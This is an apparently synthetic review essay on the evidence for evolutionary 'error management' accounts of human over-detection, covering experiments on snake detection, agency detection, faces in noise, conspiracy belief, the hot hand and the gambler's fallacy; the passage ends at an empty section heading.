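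### Snakes, sticks and what counts as a false detection

Haselton and Nettle's example of a stick that looks like a snake is the closest human equivalent to the rustle in the grass. Johnson and colleagues open their paper by claiming that people sometimes mistake sticks for snakes but rarely mistake snakes for sticks. They offer this as an illustration and cite no experiment. Even if the claim is true, it would not necessarily show a bias, because most people see far more sticks than snakes.

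Most of the evidence on snakes concerns how fast people find them. The psychologists Vanessa LoBue and Judy DeLoache studied this in adults, young children and infants, and *From just-so stories to evidence*, a University of Basel teaching page by Fabian Müller, summarises the findings. Children as young as three pick out snakes faster than flowers or frogs, though they have had few or no bad experiences with snakes, and infants of eight months show the same preference. Müller adds evidence from other primates, whose brains have circuits that respond faster and more strongly to snakes than to faces. Lemurs, which evolved on Madagascar without venomous snakes, see less well than primates that lived alongside such snakes.

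A child who finds a real snake quickly has made no error, so researchers have to count errors to test the lion argument. Suppose two people each look at 100 dim photographs, half of snakes and half of sticks. One recognises 48 of the snakes but also calls 20 of the sticks snakes. The other recognises 45 snakes and calls 5 sticks snakes. Both are good at finding snakes, but only the first over-detects them, with 20 false alarms to 2 misses. A test of speed alone might not distinguish the two. If the lemur comparison reflects selection by snakes, it even suggests the opposite of over-detection, because an animal with better eyesight can make fewer misses and fewer false alarms.

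Snakes differ from flowers and frogs in shape as well as danger, so people may be quick to spot anything long and curved. Comparing snakes with coils of rope would help to separate the two explanations, because rope has the shape without the danger. Learning seems a less promising explanation of why eight-month-old infants find snakes quickly, though it could well affect adults' responses.

### Prepared fear and taste aversion

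Someone can spot a snake quickly without fearing it, or be terrified of snakes and never mistake a stick for one, so fear is a separate matter. Müller reports that people fear snakes and spiders more readily than guns or electrical outlets, which kill more people. In 2001 the psychologists Arne Öhman and Susan Mineka proposed that an evolved module in the brain produces such fears and makes them easy to learn. Psychologists call these fears "prepared."

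Heyes, Chater and Dwyer (2020) argue that selection has prepared people mostly by changing what they notice and what interests them, leaving central processes such as learning much as they were. On their view, snakes attract attention, and people who pay more attention to snakes will learn more about them, and learn to fear them, by ordinary means. They think many of these changes came about through the Baldwin effect, in which selection gradually makes it easier to acquire something that individuals once had to learn from scratch.

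This is a problem for extending the lion argument to reasoning. If selection only directs attention, a forager may glance at every curved thing on the path, but she can look again and see that it is a root. Selection need not have changed how much evidence she needs to decide that it is a snake, or how she connects causes with effects.

Heyes and colleagues make the same argument about taste aversion, which would otherwise be the best example of selection shaping judgements about causes. In the 1960s the psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues found that rats readily learned to avoid a taste if they later fell ill, but seldom connected illness with a light or a noise. People seem to learn in a similar way. Someone who eats oysters, happens to catch a stomach bug that night and can't face oysters for years has linked two unrelated events, but has lost little by it. This is perhaps the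 closest everyday match to Foster and Kokko's false associations. However, Heyes and colleagues write that Garcia's effects "have not withstood the test of time".

That verdict is a strong one, since textbooks treated these findings as settled for decades, and psychologists who accept Garcia's account may well resist it. But even if they are right, their account adds little support for the general form of the lion argument. A mechanism that links sickness to food but not to lights or noises is narrow by design, as is a fear of spiders that does not extend to electrical outlets. Müller treats this narrowness as evidence for an adaptation, because it is hard to explain by learning alone. He concludes that erring on the side of caution is a design principle that tends to arise under selection whenever one error does more harm than the other, rather than a single trait with a single history.

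Such a principle can hold for snakes without making people over-detect anything else. Where false alarms did more harm than misses, the same principle would have made people slow to detect what was there.

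## Unseen agents, faces in noise and conspiracy theories

If people over-detect anything besides snakes and approaching sounds, it is most likely agents. Lions, leopards and hostile strangers are all agents, and failing to notice one could be fatal. The fourth premise of the lion argument makes a stronger claim, that people still over-detect agents today, in woods without predators and in the evening news.

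### What hyperactive agency detection predicts

Barrett extended Guthrie's idea from people to anything that acts on purpose, whether predator, prey or spirit. *Linking Agent Detection of Invisible Presences to the Self* explains that he also wanted to account for the intentions people attribute to whatever they sense. In his version, a walker hears a branch break in a dark wood, and hyperactive agency detection gives her the impression that someone is there. She then uses her ordinary ability to think about other minds to attribute a mood and a purpose to that someone. Barrett did not claim that such experiences are enough to produce a religion, only that they make people more willing to accept and pass on stories about spirits, which their culture usually tells already.

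*Religion and Morality* separates two versions of the proposal. In the narrow one, people make mistakes of perception, such as seeing a figure in the dark that isn't there. In the broad one, they also think agents caused patterns and events that have no obvious physical cause, as when someone attributes a crop circle to aliens. Conspiracy theories fit only the broad version, since a person who blames a financial crash on a secret committee is explaining an event rather than misperceiving something.

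We can use the threshold rule to derive predictions from the proposal. If an experimenter puts an agent in half of the trials and makes both errors equally harmless, the odds are 1 to 1, z is 1, and the best threshold is a likelihood ratio of 1. If selection has made people jumpy, they should say "yes" on weaker evidence than that. They should become jumpier when the agents are likely to be hostile, because missing a hostile agent does more harm, which raises z. And if false alarms encourage belief in spirits, people who make more of them should believe more in ghosts and gods and, on the broad version of the proposal, in conspiracies.

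### Looking for agents while frightened

*The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2019) tested these predictions in six experiments with 233 people. In four of them, people watched white dots move on a screen for two seconds. In half of the trials, 12 of the dots moved like the joints of a person walking, and in the other half the same 12 dots were scattered across the screen. Every trial also included between 48 and 192 extra dots, which made a walker hard to find. To frighten people, the experimenters showed them pictures of snakes, guns and knives or played them unsettling music. In a fifth experiment, people heard the same music and judged whether moving shapes were acting on purpose. In the sixth, they explored a dark basement or a desert in virtual reality while listening for spoken numbers in white noise.

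Neither kind of error had consequences for the participants. McKay pointed out to Maij and colleagues that a test of an evolved bias must meet this condition, because when one error has worse consequences than the other, anyone who weighs them will lean towards the less serious error.

Threat did not significantly raise people's readiness to report an agent in any of the six experiments. In the virtual basement, which frightened people most, they reported slightly fewer voices than in the desert. Across the six experiments, people reported an agent in 26% of the trials that had none. But in all five experiments with walkers or voices, they missed real agents more often than they reported agents that weren't there, the opposite of what the evolutionary explanation predicts.

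People leaned slightly towards answering "yes" only when judging the moving shapes. They saw purpose in 55% of the clips in which the shapes moved at random, compared with 10% of the clips in which they bounced off each other mechanically. However, the experimenters had programmed the random shapes never to touch, and things that never collide look as though they are avoiding each other.

The experiments have weaknesses, several of which Maij and colleagues discuss. People who see a picture of a snake have no reason to expect a walking person, so the threat may not have carried over to the task. The pictures were not always threatening either, since in one experiment the snakes and guns made people no more anxious than pictures of dirty toilets and cockroaches did. The researchers also chose their sample sizes to detect a fairly large effect, so they could easily have missed a small one.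 In most of the experiments with walkers, participants had to say whether they had perceived a human agent, and a cautious person might answer "no" while still suspecting that someone was there.

Maij and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people were more likely to mistake a rope for a snake while frightening music played. In that experiment, the thing to detect was itself dangerous. Perhaps fear lowers the threshold for detecting things that could hurt us, but not for detecting a walking figure in moving dots, as we would expect from Brilot and colleagues' model of general wariness.

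Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, varied whether the agents themselves were presented as threatening. Their 199 participants spent five minutes following a path through a dark, foggy forest in virtual reality and pressed a button whenever they detected one of the "beings" that lived there. Recorded instructions told one group that the beings were hostile and the other that they were neutral. The forest contained no beings, so every press was a false alarm.

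People who expected hostile beings pressed the button 4.89 times on average, nearly 60% more than the others, who pressed it 3.08 times. The lion argument predicts a difference in this direction, but the number of presses varied enormously from person to person (one participant pressed 61 times), and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.060). A further test could not rule out an effect large enough to matter. The study therefore provides weak evidence that threat has an effect, and the nonsignificant result should not be read as evidence that it has none.

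More anxious participants did press more often in both groups, though the link was modest. Szymanek and colleagues measured anxiety after the walk, so the imagined beings may have caused the anxiety. Maij and colleagues found a related pattern that is harder to explain this way. People who saw the world as a dangerous place, and agreed with statements such as "I often fear for my own safety", reported agents more readily, whether or not the experimenters had tried to frighten them. Under the threshold rule, someone who believes she lives among threats should report agents more readily, but she could have learned that belief from experience.

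Even a clear effect in the forest would have had more than one explanation. Hostile creatures stalk people and neutral ones mostly do not, so a participant who expected hostile beings had some reason to think one was nearby. The instructions were meant to change how harmful it would be to miss a creature without changing how likely one was to be there, which is hard to do.

### Expecting company

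Marc Andersen, who studies the psychology of religion, proposed a rival account in 2019 that centres on the base rate. It belongs to a family of theories known as predictive processing, which hold that the brain continually predicts what the senses will detect and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. When the senses provide little information, as in fog or darkness, the brain relies more on its predictions. Andersen argues that people see agents that are not there when they expect agents and the evidence is poor, and that they have no built-in tendency to see them.

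Religions supply both conditions. They tell people where spirits live and when a god may speak, and their rituals often take place in dim light or smoke. In the threshold rule, the odds against an agent change under Andersen's account, whereas z changes under the lion argument. Either change can lower the threshold, so the two accounts are easy to confuse when observing people's behaviour.

Andersen and his colleagues had already sent people into an empty virtual forest, and those led to expect more agents reported more. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, repeated the test with the walking dots. They told half of their 74 participants that 75% of the displays contained a walker and the other half that 25% did. The true figure was 50% for everyone. People who expected more walkers were more inclined to say "yes", and the difference was largest when the displays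 had the most extra dots. The difference disappeared among the 26 people who worked out the purpose of the study early, which makes it unlikely that the others were just trying to please the experimenters.

Both groups also leaned more towards "no" as added dots made the walker harder to find. The lion argument suggests the reverse, since the forager with a cost ratio of 200 did best by fleeing more readily when lions and gusts were harder to tell apart. The volunteers answered as if missing a walker mattered no more than seeing one that was not there, which was true in the laboratory. If selection had fixed a high z for agents in the human mind, it should have shown up in their answers.

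Expectation explains these results well, but it is a flexible explanation, because whenever someone sees an agent that is not there, one can say that she was expecting one. Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen add that people may have a high expectation of agents everywhere, either because they have spent their lives among other people or because the expectation evolved. If it evolved, the two accounts are nearly the same, which is the problem McKay and Efferson found in inferring belief from behaviour.

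Neil Van Leeuwen and Michiel van Elk, who are also among the experimenters above, have suggested a different account, in which belief acts later, when people interpret an odd experience. Someone who believes in ghosts hears a creak and thinks of a ghost, while someone who does not thinks of the floorboards. The foggy forest experiment offers some support for this. After walking through the same forest, participants who had heard that the beings were hostile described predatory animals and something like Slender Man, a monster from internet fiction, while those who had heard that they were neutral imagined forest fairies, or creatures that were "shy and harmless".

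Most of these reports began with a sound, and some participants realised that they had been hearing their own virtual footsteps. This fits another explanation of unseen presences, which *Linking Agent Detection of Invisible Presences to the Self* draws from neuroscience. A person senses someone nearby, on this account, when her brain receives conflicting signals about her own body and misattributes them. Such a conflict is likely in virtual reality, where people hear footsteps without moving their legs. The explanation does not require that one kind of error was ever worse than another.

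### Faces in noise and faces in things

Guthrie's book takes its title from the face in the clouds, the example most people recognise. Experimenters can easily get people to see faces that are not there. Maij and colleagues cite studies in which people reported faces in 30% to 40% of pictures that contained only random noise. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* describes a study in which merely suggesting that letters or faces might be present led people to report them over a third of the time.

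The letters are a problem for the lion argument, because our ancestors lost nothing by missing a letter of the alphabet. To show that people are especially prone to seeing faces that aren't there, a researcher has to compare faces with something harmless. Müller and Hartmann (2023) used houses in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*. Half of their 723 participants looked for faces and half for houses, and each judged 200 noisy pictures. Some of the pictures were pure noise, and the researchers excluded two of these because they happened to contain something that looked like a face.

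People saw a house in 25% of the pure-noise pictures and a face in 17%. They were also better at telling faces from noise than houses from noise, although the researchers had hidden the faces under more noise. They needed slightly stronger evidence to report a face than a house. So people were highly sensitive to faces, but there was no sign that they had an especially low threshold for reporting them. The comparison is imperfect because the houses varied more than the faces, so people had a vaguer idea of what would count as a house.

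People also had more false alarms when they expected more faces or houses. In the second half of the experiment, the researchers truthfully told some people that one picture in four would contain a face or house, and others that three in four would. False alarms were 15% in the first group and 26% in the second, compared with 22% when half of the pictures contained one. The high rate of false alarms in studies of pure noise is therefore probably partly a reasonable response to being told by an experimenter that faces may be there.

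Seeing a face in an object differs from reporting one in noise. A driver who sees a grin on the front of a car has noticed a real resemblance and does not think that the car is alive. Most faces in clouds are like this, so they are poor examples of false positives. If selection trained human attention on anything with two spots above a line, people would notice many such resemblances and correct themselves at once. Heyes and colleagues' view, that selection changes what people notice but not how they reason, predicts this. Someone who concludes that Martians carved the hill on Mars that resembles a face has made an additional mistake, which the readiness to notice faces does not explain.

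### Feeling out of control

Whitson and Galinsky (2008), in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*, proposed that people who feel they have lost control of their lives see false patterns to make the world feel orderly again. This explanation competes with the lion argument because it predicts that fear without loss of control should have no effect.

Their evidence came from six small experiments, with between 25 and 50 people in each. In one, the experimenters gave some participants random feedback on a puzzle, so their answers made no difference to it, and then showed everyone 24 grainy pictures, half of which contained a hidden image. Nearly everyone found the real images. In the 12 pictures without one, people who had received random feedback saw 5.2 images on average, and the others saw 3.5. In another experiment, some people recalled a threatening event they could control,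 and others recalled one they could not. The second group saw 2.9 images in ten pictures of scattered dots, compared with 0.9 for the first, and thought conspiracies more likely in a set of ambiguous stories.

Other experiments found similar effects on superstition and investment. People who recalled a time when they lacked control were more inclined to link knocking on wood with success at a meeting. People who read that the stock market was volatile remembered about five negative statements about a company when there had been four, and fewer of them invested in it. In the last experiment, people who recalled a loss of control and then thought about their most important values saw no more false patterns than a comparison group.

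Whitson and Galinsky conceded that their samples were small but argued that their consistent results were reassuring, because small samples need large effects to reach significance. That is also a reason for doubt, because it means the published differences will tend to exaggerate the true ones. All but one of the main comparisons across the six experiments had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, but one would expect real effects of any size to produce a few clearly non-significant results and a few very small p-values.

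Michiel van Elk and Lodder then tried the same approach in seven experiments, reported in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018). Threats to people's sense of control had no effect on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs or the detection of agents. The statistical analysis favoured no effect over an effect. Van Elk and Lodder also reanalysed an earlier meta-analysis and found strong signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results rather than failures.

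*What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* lists further failures. In a preregistered replication, threatening people's sense of control did not strengthen their belief in a controlling god, and a meta-analysis found only a small, non-significant effect on belief in conspiracies. The paper also notes that most of these attempts changed either how they threatened control or what they measured, so few were exact replications. Remembering a bad day may not be enough to make anyone feel powerless.

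Some evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to dismiss. Whitson and Galinsky cite fishermen in the Trobriand Islands, who have far more rituals for fishing in the dangerous deep sea than in shallow water, and parachutists, who are more likely to see a figure in visual noise just before a jump than at an earlier time. However, the fishermen's rituals can be explained without a need for control. A ritual takes no more effort in deep water than in shallow water, and its benefit if it works is much greater, so Foster and Kokko's inequality, pb > c, would lead to the same difference. The parachutists' case is closer to the lion story, though what they saw in the noise was no danger to them.

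### Do people who see more believe more?

The third prediction links false alarms to belief. Maij and colleagues found no connection between readiness to report agents and religious or paranormal belief among 130 of their participants. Neither the forest experiment nor the later one with walkers found a direct link to supernatural belief. Few participants in Maij's experiments or the forest experiment were believers, so a connection would be hard to detect. However, an earlier study by van Elk found that paranormal believers saw walkers that were not there more often than sceptics did.

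A correlation between supernatural belief and false alarms would be hard to interpret anyway. People who believe in ghosts expect to meet one now and then, and by Andersen's account this expectation should lead them to make more false alarms. Many people also learn about gods from their parents long before they hear anything strange at night.

The best-known evidence on conspiracy theories comes from *Connecting the dots* (van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio, 2017). In its first study, 264 Americans looked at ten random sets of ten coin tosses and rated each from "completely random" to "completely determined". They also rated their belief in nine well-known conspiracy theories, nine invented ones about the energy drink Red Bull, and a set of supernatural claims. People who saw the tosses as more determined tended to believe more in all three. The correlations were 0.37 for the well-known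 theories, 0.44 for the invented ones and 0.38 for the supernatural claims, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

To test whether seeing patterns causes belief, van Prooijen and colleagues told half of the 223 people in a second study to search the coin tosses for patterns by intuition, and reminded the other half that each toss was independent. The first group saw more of a pattern (4.03 against 3.32 on a seven-point scale) but were no more inclined to believe in conspiracies or the supernatural. The researchers point to an indirect effect, in which the instructions changed how much pattern people saw, and that in turn predicted belief. Only the first link was tested experimentally, so the data cannot show that seeing more patterns changed anyone's beliefs.

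Salim (2025), in *Replication of Study 2 by van Prooijen et al*, repeated the study with 227 people as a course project at Stanford. The instruction worked better than before (4.15 against 3.16) but again did not change belief. The correlations with belief were much weaker than in the original study.

| Belief | Correlation with seeing patterns, van Prooijen and colleagues | Correlation with seeing patterns, Salim |
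|---|---|---|
| Well-known conspiracy theories | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Invented conspiracy theories | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| The supernatural | 0.32 | 0.11 |

Of Salim's three correlations, only the one for invented theories was statistically significant.

The third study in *Connecting the dots* is the most informative, because it includes real patterns. Some of its 214 participants rated paintings by Victor Vasarely, which have regular designs, and the others rated paintings by Jackson Pollock, which look like random splashes. People who saw patterns in the Pollocks believed more in conspiracies (0.36 for the well-known theories) and in the supernatural (0.32). Seeing patterns in the Vasarelys was unrelated to belief in conspiracies and was associated with less belief in the supernatural (−0.31).

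This counts against the idea that believers are just quicker to see patterns. People with a low threshold should report more of both real and illusory patterns, although nearly everyone saw patterns in the Vasarelys, so there was little room for believers to see more. Someone who is bad at telling patterns from noise would be expected to see patterns that are not there and miss some that are. Oddly, people who claimed to know the paintings better also believed more in the supernatural, with a correlation of 0.56, higher than any correlation with seeing patterns. Hardly anyone recognised the paintings, so these people may have overestimated their knowledge in general, as van Prooijen and colleagues suggest, or may just have tended to give high ratings.

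A 2015 study by Dieguez, Wagner-Egger and Gauvrit counts against these findings. They asked people how random various strings of two symbols looked, from simple strings to complex ones, and found no relationship between their answers and belief in conspiracies. If conspiracy believers needed less evidence before rejecting chance, they should have rejected it more often here.

### Poor sensitivity or a low threshold

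The number of false patterns a person sees doesn't show whether they have a low threshold for reporting patterns or are poor at telling patterns from noise. Suppose two people each look at 100 faces hidden in noise and 100 pictures of noise alone, and both report 30 false faces. One misses 10 of the real faces and the other misses 30. The first has a low threshold, since she makes three false alarms for every miss. The second makes equal numbers of both errors, so she has no bias either way and is worse at telling faces from noise. The lion argument predicts the first kind of person. It doesn't explain why selection would favour the second, since poor sensitivity means more missed lions as well as more false ones.

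Müller and Hartmann's experiment with faces and houses was designed to separate sensitivity from threshold. People who believed more strongly in the paranormal had both lower sensitivity and a lower threshold. People with a stronger general tendency to believe in conspiracies also had lower sensitivity, but their threshold was not reliably different. Belief in COVID-19 conspiracies was related to neither measure, although Hartmann and Müller (2023), in *Illusory perception of visual patterns in pure noise*, had reported that people who saw more objects in pure noise believed more of these conspiracies.

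Paranormal belief fits the lion argument in part, but belief in conspiracy theories hardly fits it. Both effects are tiny. Someone whose paranormal belief is one standard deviation above average would make about 24 false alarms per 100 pictures, compared with 22 for the average person. Based on the published estimates, the lower threshold accounts for roughly 70% of that increase and poorer sensitivity for the rest.

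Believers in the paranormal did not miss fewer real pictures, and Müller and Hartmann take this as a sign that believers were not merely inclined to say "yes". But believers could also have had both a lower threshold for saying "yes", which reduces misses, and poorer sensitivity, which increases them, with the two effects nearly cancelling out.

After each picture, people also rated how certain they were, which bears on the third premise, about belief and precaution. Stronger believers of every kind were more confident in their false alarms. A person who says "yes" only to be on the safe side should be less sure than usual, so these believers seem to have been convinced. But because their confidence distinguishes them from other participants, it does not show that people in general over-detect.

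Conspiracy believers made more false alarms than other people only when three-quarters of the pictures contained a face or a house. Müller and Hartmann suggest that a long run of real patterns misleads believers more than it does other people. If so, their extra false alarms would come from what they had come to expect.

### Distrust and what people hear from others

People usually hear conspiracy theories from someone else, who has already connected the events and named the culprits. The listener has to decide whom to trust, and we learn little about that decision from the fact that people see faces in static.

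Some of the findings in *Connecting the dots* could be explained by distrust as well as by pattern perception. One well-known theory on the questionnaire was that the American government conceals a lot of information from the public. A person could agree because she remembers Watergate, without perceiving a false pattern. The invented theories about Red Bull were meant to exclude such influences, since nobody could have heard them before. People who believed the well-known theories also tended to believe the invented ones, with a correlation of 0.70, much higher than the correlation of either with seeing patterns in coin tosses. A general suspicion of powerful organisations would produce that result. It might even affect the coin tosses, because a suspicious participant may doubt that a psychologist's sequences are really random. That doubt would have been understandable, since the first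 set that van Prooijen and colleagues showed happened to be the same forwards as backwards.

Teaching matters too, and there is experimental evidence for this. In the fifth study in *Connecting the dots*, researchers changed how strongly people believed one conspiracy theory, and this changed how much pattern they saw in world events. Belief influenced perception, whereas the lion argument requires perception to influence belief. Müller and Hartmann's figures suggest that education also affects belief, but not how readily people see faces and houses in noise. More educated people believed less in conspiracies, with correlations of around −0.3, yet they made as many false alarms as everyone else.

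A defender of the lion argument could reply that rivals who plotted in secret were also a deadly danger, so missing a real plot was as bad as missing a lion. That may be so, but it is a new claim about the harm done by missing a plot, and it would predict a low threshold for suspecting plots in particular. To test it, researchers would need to present people with true and false conspiracies under equal stakes and count how often they suspect false plots and how often they fail to suspect real ones.

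## Streaks, coincidences, false causes and missed patterns

Many of the errors that people explain with the lion argument involve no agent. A gambler who thinks that red is due, or a patient who credits a useless remedy, has misjudged what can happen by chance. If the lion argument covers these errors, people should reject chance on too little evidence in any kind of sequence. Psychologists and economists have several other explanations, which make different predictions about which errors people will make and when.

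### The hot hand

Many basketball players and fans believe in the hot hand, the idea that a player who has just made a few shots is more likely than usual to make the next one. Macmillan Learning's *Hot and Cold Streaks in Basketball and the Stock Market* describes a survey in which nine out of ten fans agreed. Professional players on the Philadelphia 76ers estimated that they were about 25% more likely to score after a hit than after a miss.

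The psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested the belief in the hot hand in 1985. In their main experiment, 26 college players took shots, usually 100 each, from a distance at which the researchers expected them to make about half. The average player made 49% of shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses, a difference that could easily be chance. They concluded that the belief was "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". For the next thirty years, the hot hand was a standard example of people seeing patterns in noise.

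The economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo then found a mistake in the analysis. Their 2018 paper, *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, illustrates it with three tosses of a fair coin. Suppose someone writes down only the tosses that come straight after a head and calculates the share that are heads. The table lists the eight equally likely sequences.

| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Share that are heads |
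|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | ½ |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The average of the six shares is 5/12, or about 42%, although the coin is fair. Across the six sequences, eight tosses follow a head, and four of those eight are heads. The bias comes from averaging over sequences, which counts each sequence once no matter how many of its tosses follow a head. HHH has two such tosses, both heads, but counts the same as HTT, which has only one, a tail.

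Gilovich and colleagues averaged over players in the same way. According to Miller and Sanjurjo, someone who makes half of 100 shots purely by chance will, on average, appear to do 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The real players did about 3 points better. After correcting for each player's own success rate, Miller and Sanjurjo put the difference at 13 points, about as large as the gap between a middling three-point shooter in the professional league and the best one. Of the 25 players they could compare, 19 did better after hits. If this is right, the fans had noticed a real pattern that the researchers missed.

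It is unclear how common the effect is. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, reanalysed the same data and allowed for the number of players tested. They found clear evidence against chance for only one of the 26, who made 16 shots in a row right after missing 15 of 18. They also calculated that the available experiments are too small to detect streakiness of a plausible size. Real games are even harder to interpret, because opponents may guard a successful shooter more closely. Pelechrinis and Winston (2022), in *The hot hand in the wild*, found that some players do have hot streaks in games, but that the average player does worse than expected after several hits. Teams may also be slightly streaky. *From streaks to synergies* (2026) reports that in professional basketball, runs of six wins are about 1.15 times as common as chance predicts, while short runs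 match chance.

The lion argument requires over-detection, so we need to know whether people think the hot hand is stronger than it is. The evidence on this is thinner. The blog post *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015) argues that two of the three findings from 1985 survive: fans think the effect is far larger than it is, and they see hot hands even in random sequences. But Miller and Sanjurjo describe a study in which semi-professional players ranked their teammates by how much each improved after three hits. The rankings correlated fairly well (0.60) with the results of a shooting test that the players had not watched. Ritzwoller and Romano conclude that nobody has yet measured belief and performance in ways that allow a direct comparison.

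### Expecting clumps

In 2009 the psychologist Andreas Wilke and the anthropologist Clark Barrett offered an evolutionary explanation of the hot hand that does not require misses to do more harm than false alarms. Fruit, game and water usually occur in clumps, because plants and animals gather where conditions suit them and where others of their kind are. So someone who has just found berries on one bush should expect berries on the next. If that expectation is right 70% of the time, she should hold it even when both kinds of error are equally harmful.

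To test the idea, Wilke and Barrett wrote a computer game. Science News' *In the Zone* describes players searching for fruit trees in a forest and for modern resources such as parking spaces, with 100 trials in each case. After each trial, players predicted whether the next one would be a hit or a miss. The sequences were random, but American students and Shuar people, who hunt and grow crops in Ecuador, both tended to expect streaks, most strongly for natural resources. The exception was American students predicting coin tosses, perhaps because they knew how coins behave.

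Other findings fit this explanation. Haselton and colleagues describe an earlier computer game in which people searching for food in patches decided when to move on by rules that suit clumped food, even when the food was spread evenly. They therefore class the expectation of streaks as a useful short cut, not an effect of error management. Clumped food changes the base rate, as in Andersen's account of unseen agents, and not the cost ratio, as a deadly lion does in Barrett's.

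McKay and Efferson argued that Wilke and Barrett's experiment did not prove that players believed in streaks. Wilke and Barrett paid the same for every correct guess and took nothing away for a wrong one, so neither error was worse than the other, as a test of belief requires. But when a sequence is random, every way of guessing does equally well, so a player who knew it was random could still predict streaks without losing anything. McKay and Efferson suggested using sequences in which expecting streaks would do harm. For example, if players know that a sequence contains exactly 50 hits and 50 misses, and the first two are hits, the chance of a third is 48 in 98, so they should guess a miss. Sequences that tend to alternate would be a still better test.

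Scheibehenne, Wilke and Todd (2011), in *Expectations of clumpy resources influence predictions of sequential events*, ran a test of that kind. Their 238 students saw two simulated slot machines side by side, each showing one of two symbols at a time. One machine was random, and the other was streaky for some students and alternating for the rest. The experimenters told the students that one machine was faulty, explained how streaks or alternation could help them predict it, and promised $50 to each of the two best predictors. After some practice on both machines, students chose which one to bet on in each of 208 rounds.

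Students who had a streaky machine chose it 70.1% of the time, but those who had an equally predictable alternating machine chose it only 47.3% of the time. At a middle level of alternation, the symbol changed on 70% of rounds, so a student who always bet on a change would have been right 70% of the time. These students were right about 52% of the time, and they chose the alternating machine less and less as the session went on. Students came to prefer the alternating machine only when its symbol changed on 80% of rounds.

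The expectation of streaks can therefore be strong enough to reduce people's winnings, which is the evidence McKay and Efferson had asked for. But it need not be a belief about the machine. Scheibehenne and colleagues point out that the students mostly repeated a guess that had just been right and changed one that had just been wrong, as animals repeat whatever brought a reward.

The result is awkward for the lion argument because the students missed a real pattern. People who simply needed too little evidence to see patterns would have noticed the alternating machine sooner than others. The psychologists Ruma Falk and Clifford Konold asked people to judge grids of 100 squares, half of them filled. Neighbouring squares in a random grid differ about half of the time, but people thought grids were most random when neighbours differed 60% to 65% of the time. A low threshold for patterns would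 make people accept a narrower range of grids as random, excluding more of both the streaky and the alternating ones. Falk and Konold found instead that the range is shifted towards alternation, so people see streaks in randomness and randomness in mild alternation.

Experience seems to affect where the band lies. In *Hot hand thinking in children* (2025), Wilke, DeLaBruere and colleagues asked 346 children in the United States and Germany to help a rabbit guess which of 40 spots had carrots. The children knew that half of the spots had them, so a perfect reasoner would have predicted a change from the last spot more often than a repeat. Children aged 5 to 7 predicted a change only about 40% of the time, children aged 8 to 10 about half of the time, and adults 52% of the time. This fits the idea that children expect clumps early on and that the expectation fades with experience, although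 three-year-olds predicted a change 47% of the time, so they expected streaks less than five-year-olds did. Wilke and colleagues also cite a study in which rhesus macaques expected streaks in random sequences, so the expectation may be older than our species.

Wilke and colleagues argue that expecting clumps helps where clumps exist and does no harm where events are random. Their case depends on what the natural world is like, and they have checked that directly. In a 2018 survey of 15 kinds of resource, from geese and cows to café seats and parking spaces, Wilke and others found that most were clumped, few were random, and hardly any were evenly spread. Wilke and colleagues mention error management theory in support, but their argument does not require a miss to be worse than a false alarm.

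### Streaks and reversals

The gambler's fallacy is the expectation that a streak in a random sequence is about to end. A roulette player who has seen black come up six times in a row bets on red, although earlier spins do not affect the next one. A believer in the hot hand expects the streak to continue. Both treat independent events as connected, so we cannot predict which mistake a given person will make from the claim that people see too many patterns.

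The same people can make both mistakes. In a 2005 study of casino video, the economists Rachel Croson and James Sundali found that roulette players tended to bet against an outcome that had just come up several times in a row, but also placed more bets after winning than after losing. The players seemed to expect the wheel's streaks to end and their own luck to last. Peter Ayton and Ilan Fischer found the same combination in a 2004 experiment, in which volunteers expected a simulated roulette wheel to change colour after a run, yet became more confident in their own next guess after a run of correct ones.

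Tversky and Kahneman offered one explanation of both errors in their 1971 paper *Belief in the law of small numbers*. They argued that people expect even a small sample to resemble the population it comes from. Someone who knows that a fair coin gives half heads in the long run expects close to half heads in six tosses. The paper reported that researchers make the same mistake, with academics badly underestimating how large a sample their own experiments would need.

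The economist Matthew Rabin later turned the idea into a model. In a simple version, a spectator thinks of every ten coin tosses as draws from a bag that contains exactly five heads and five tails. After three heads, only two of the remaining seven draws are heads, so she commits the gambler's fallacy and puts the chance of another head at 29%. Suppose she then watches a basketball player whose shots each have an even chance of going in. By the same reasoning, she expects three shots in a row to all go in or all miss one time in six, but chance produces such runs one time in four. She sees more runs than she expects from chance, and concludes that the player has hot and cold spells.

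On this account, she has the right threshold but a mistaken idea of what noise looks like. Similarly, a forager who believed the wind was quieter than it is would run from too many gusts, even if she weighed the danger perfectly.

The account also helps predict which error people will make. They should commit the gambler's fallacy when they are sure the process is random and know its odds, and otherwise believe in the hot hand. Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, showed people sequences from a mechanical device, a person pursuing a goal and a financial market. People mostly expected streaks to continue, and longer streaks strengthened this expectation. They leaned towards a reversal only when a random device had a known, fixed 50% chance.

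Expecting a streak to continue is often sensible, because someone who does not know a player's ability should raise her estimate of it after five hits. The gambler's fallacy is harder to defend, but Miller and Sanjurjo suggest one way experience could teach it. People meet random events in short sequences. If someone remembers the share of heads that followed a head in each sequence, but not how many tosses went into each share, the average of those shares will be below half, as in the table of three tosses. On that view, she learns the fallacy from a biased average of her own experience, and it has nothing to do with the lions or berries her ancestors encountered.

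### Why randomness is hard to recognise

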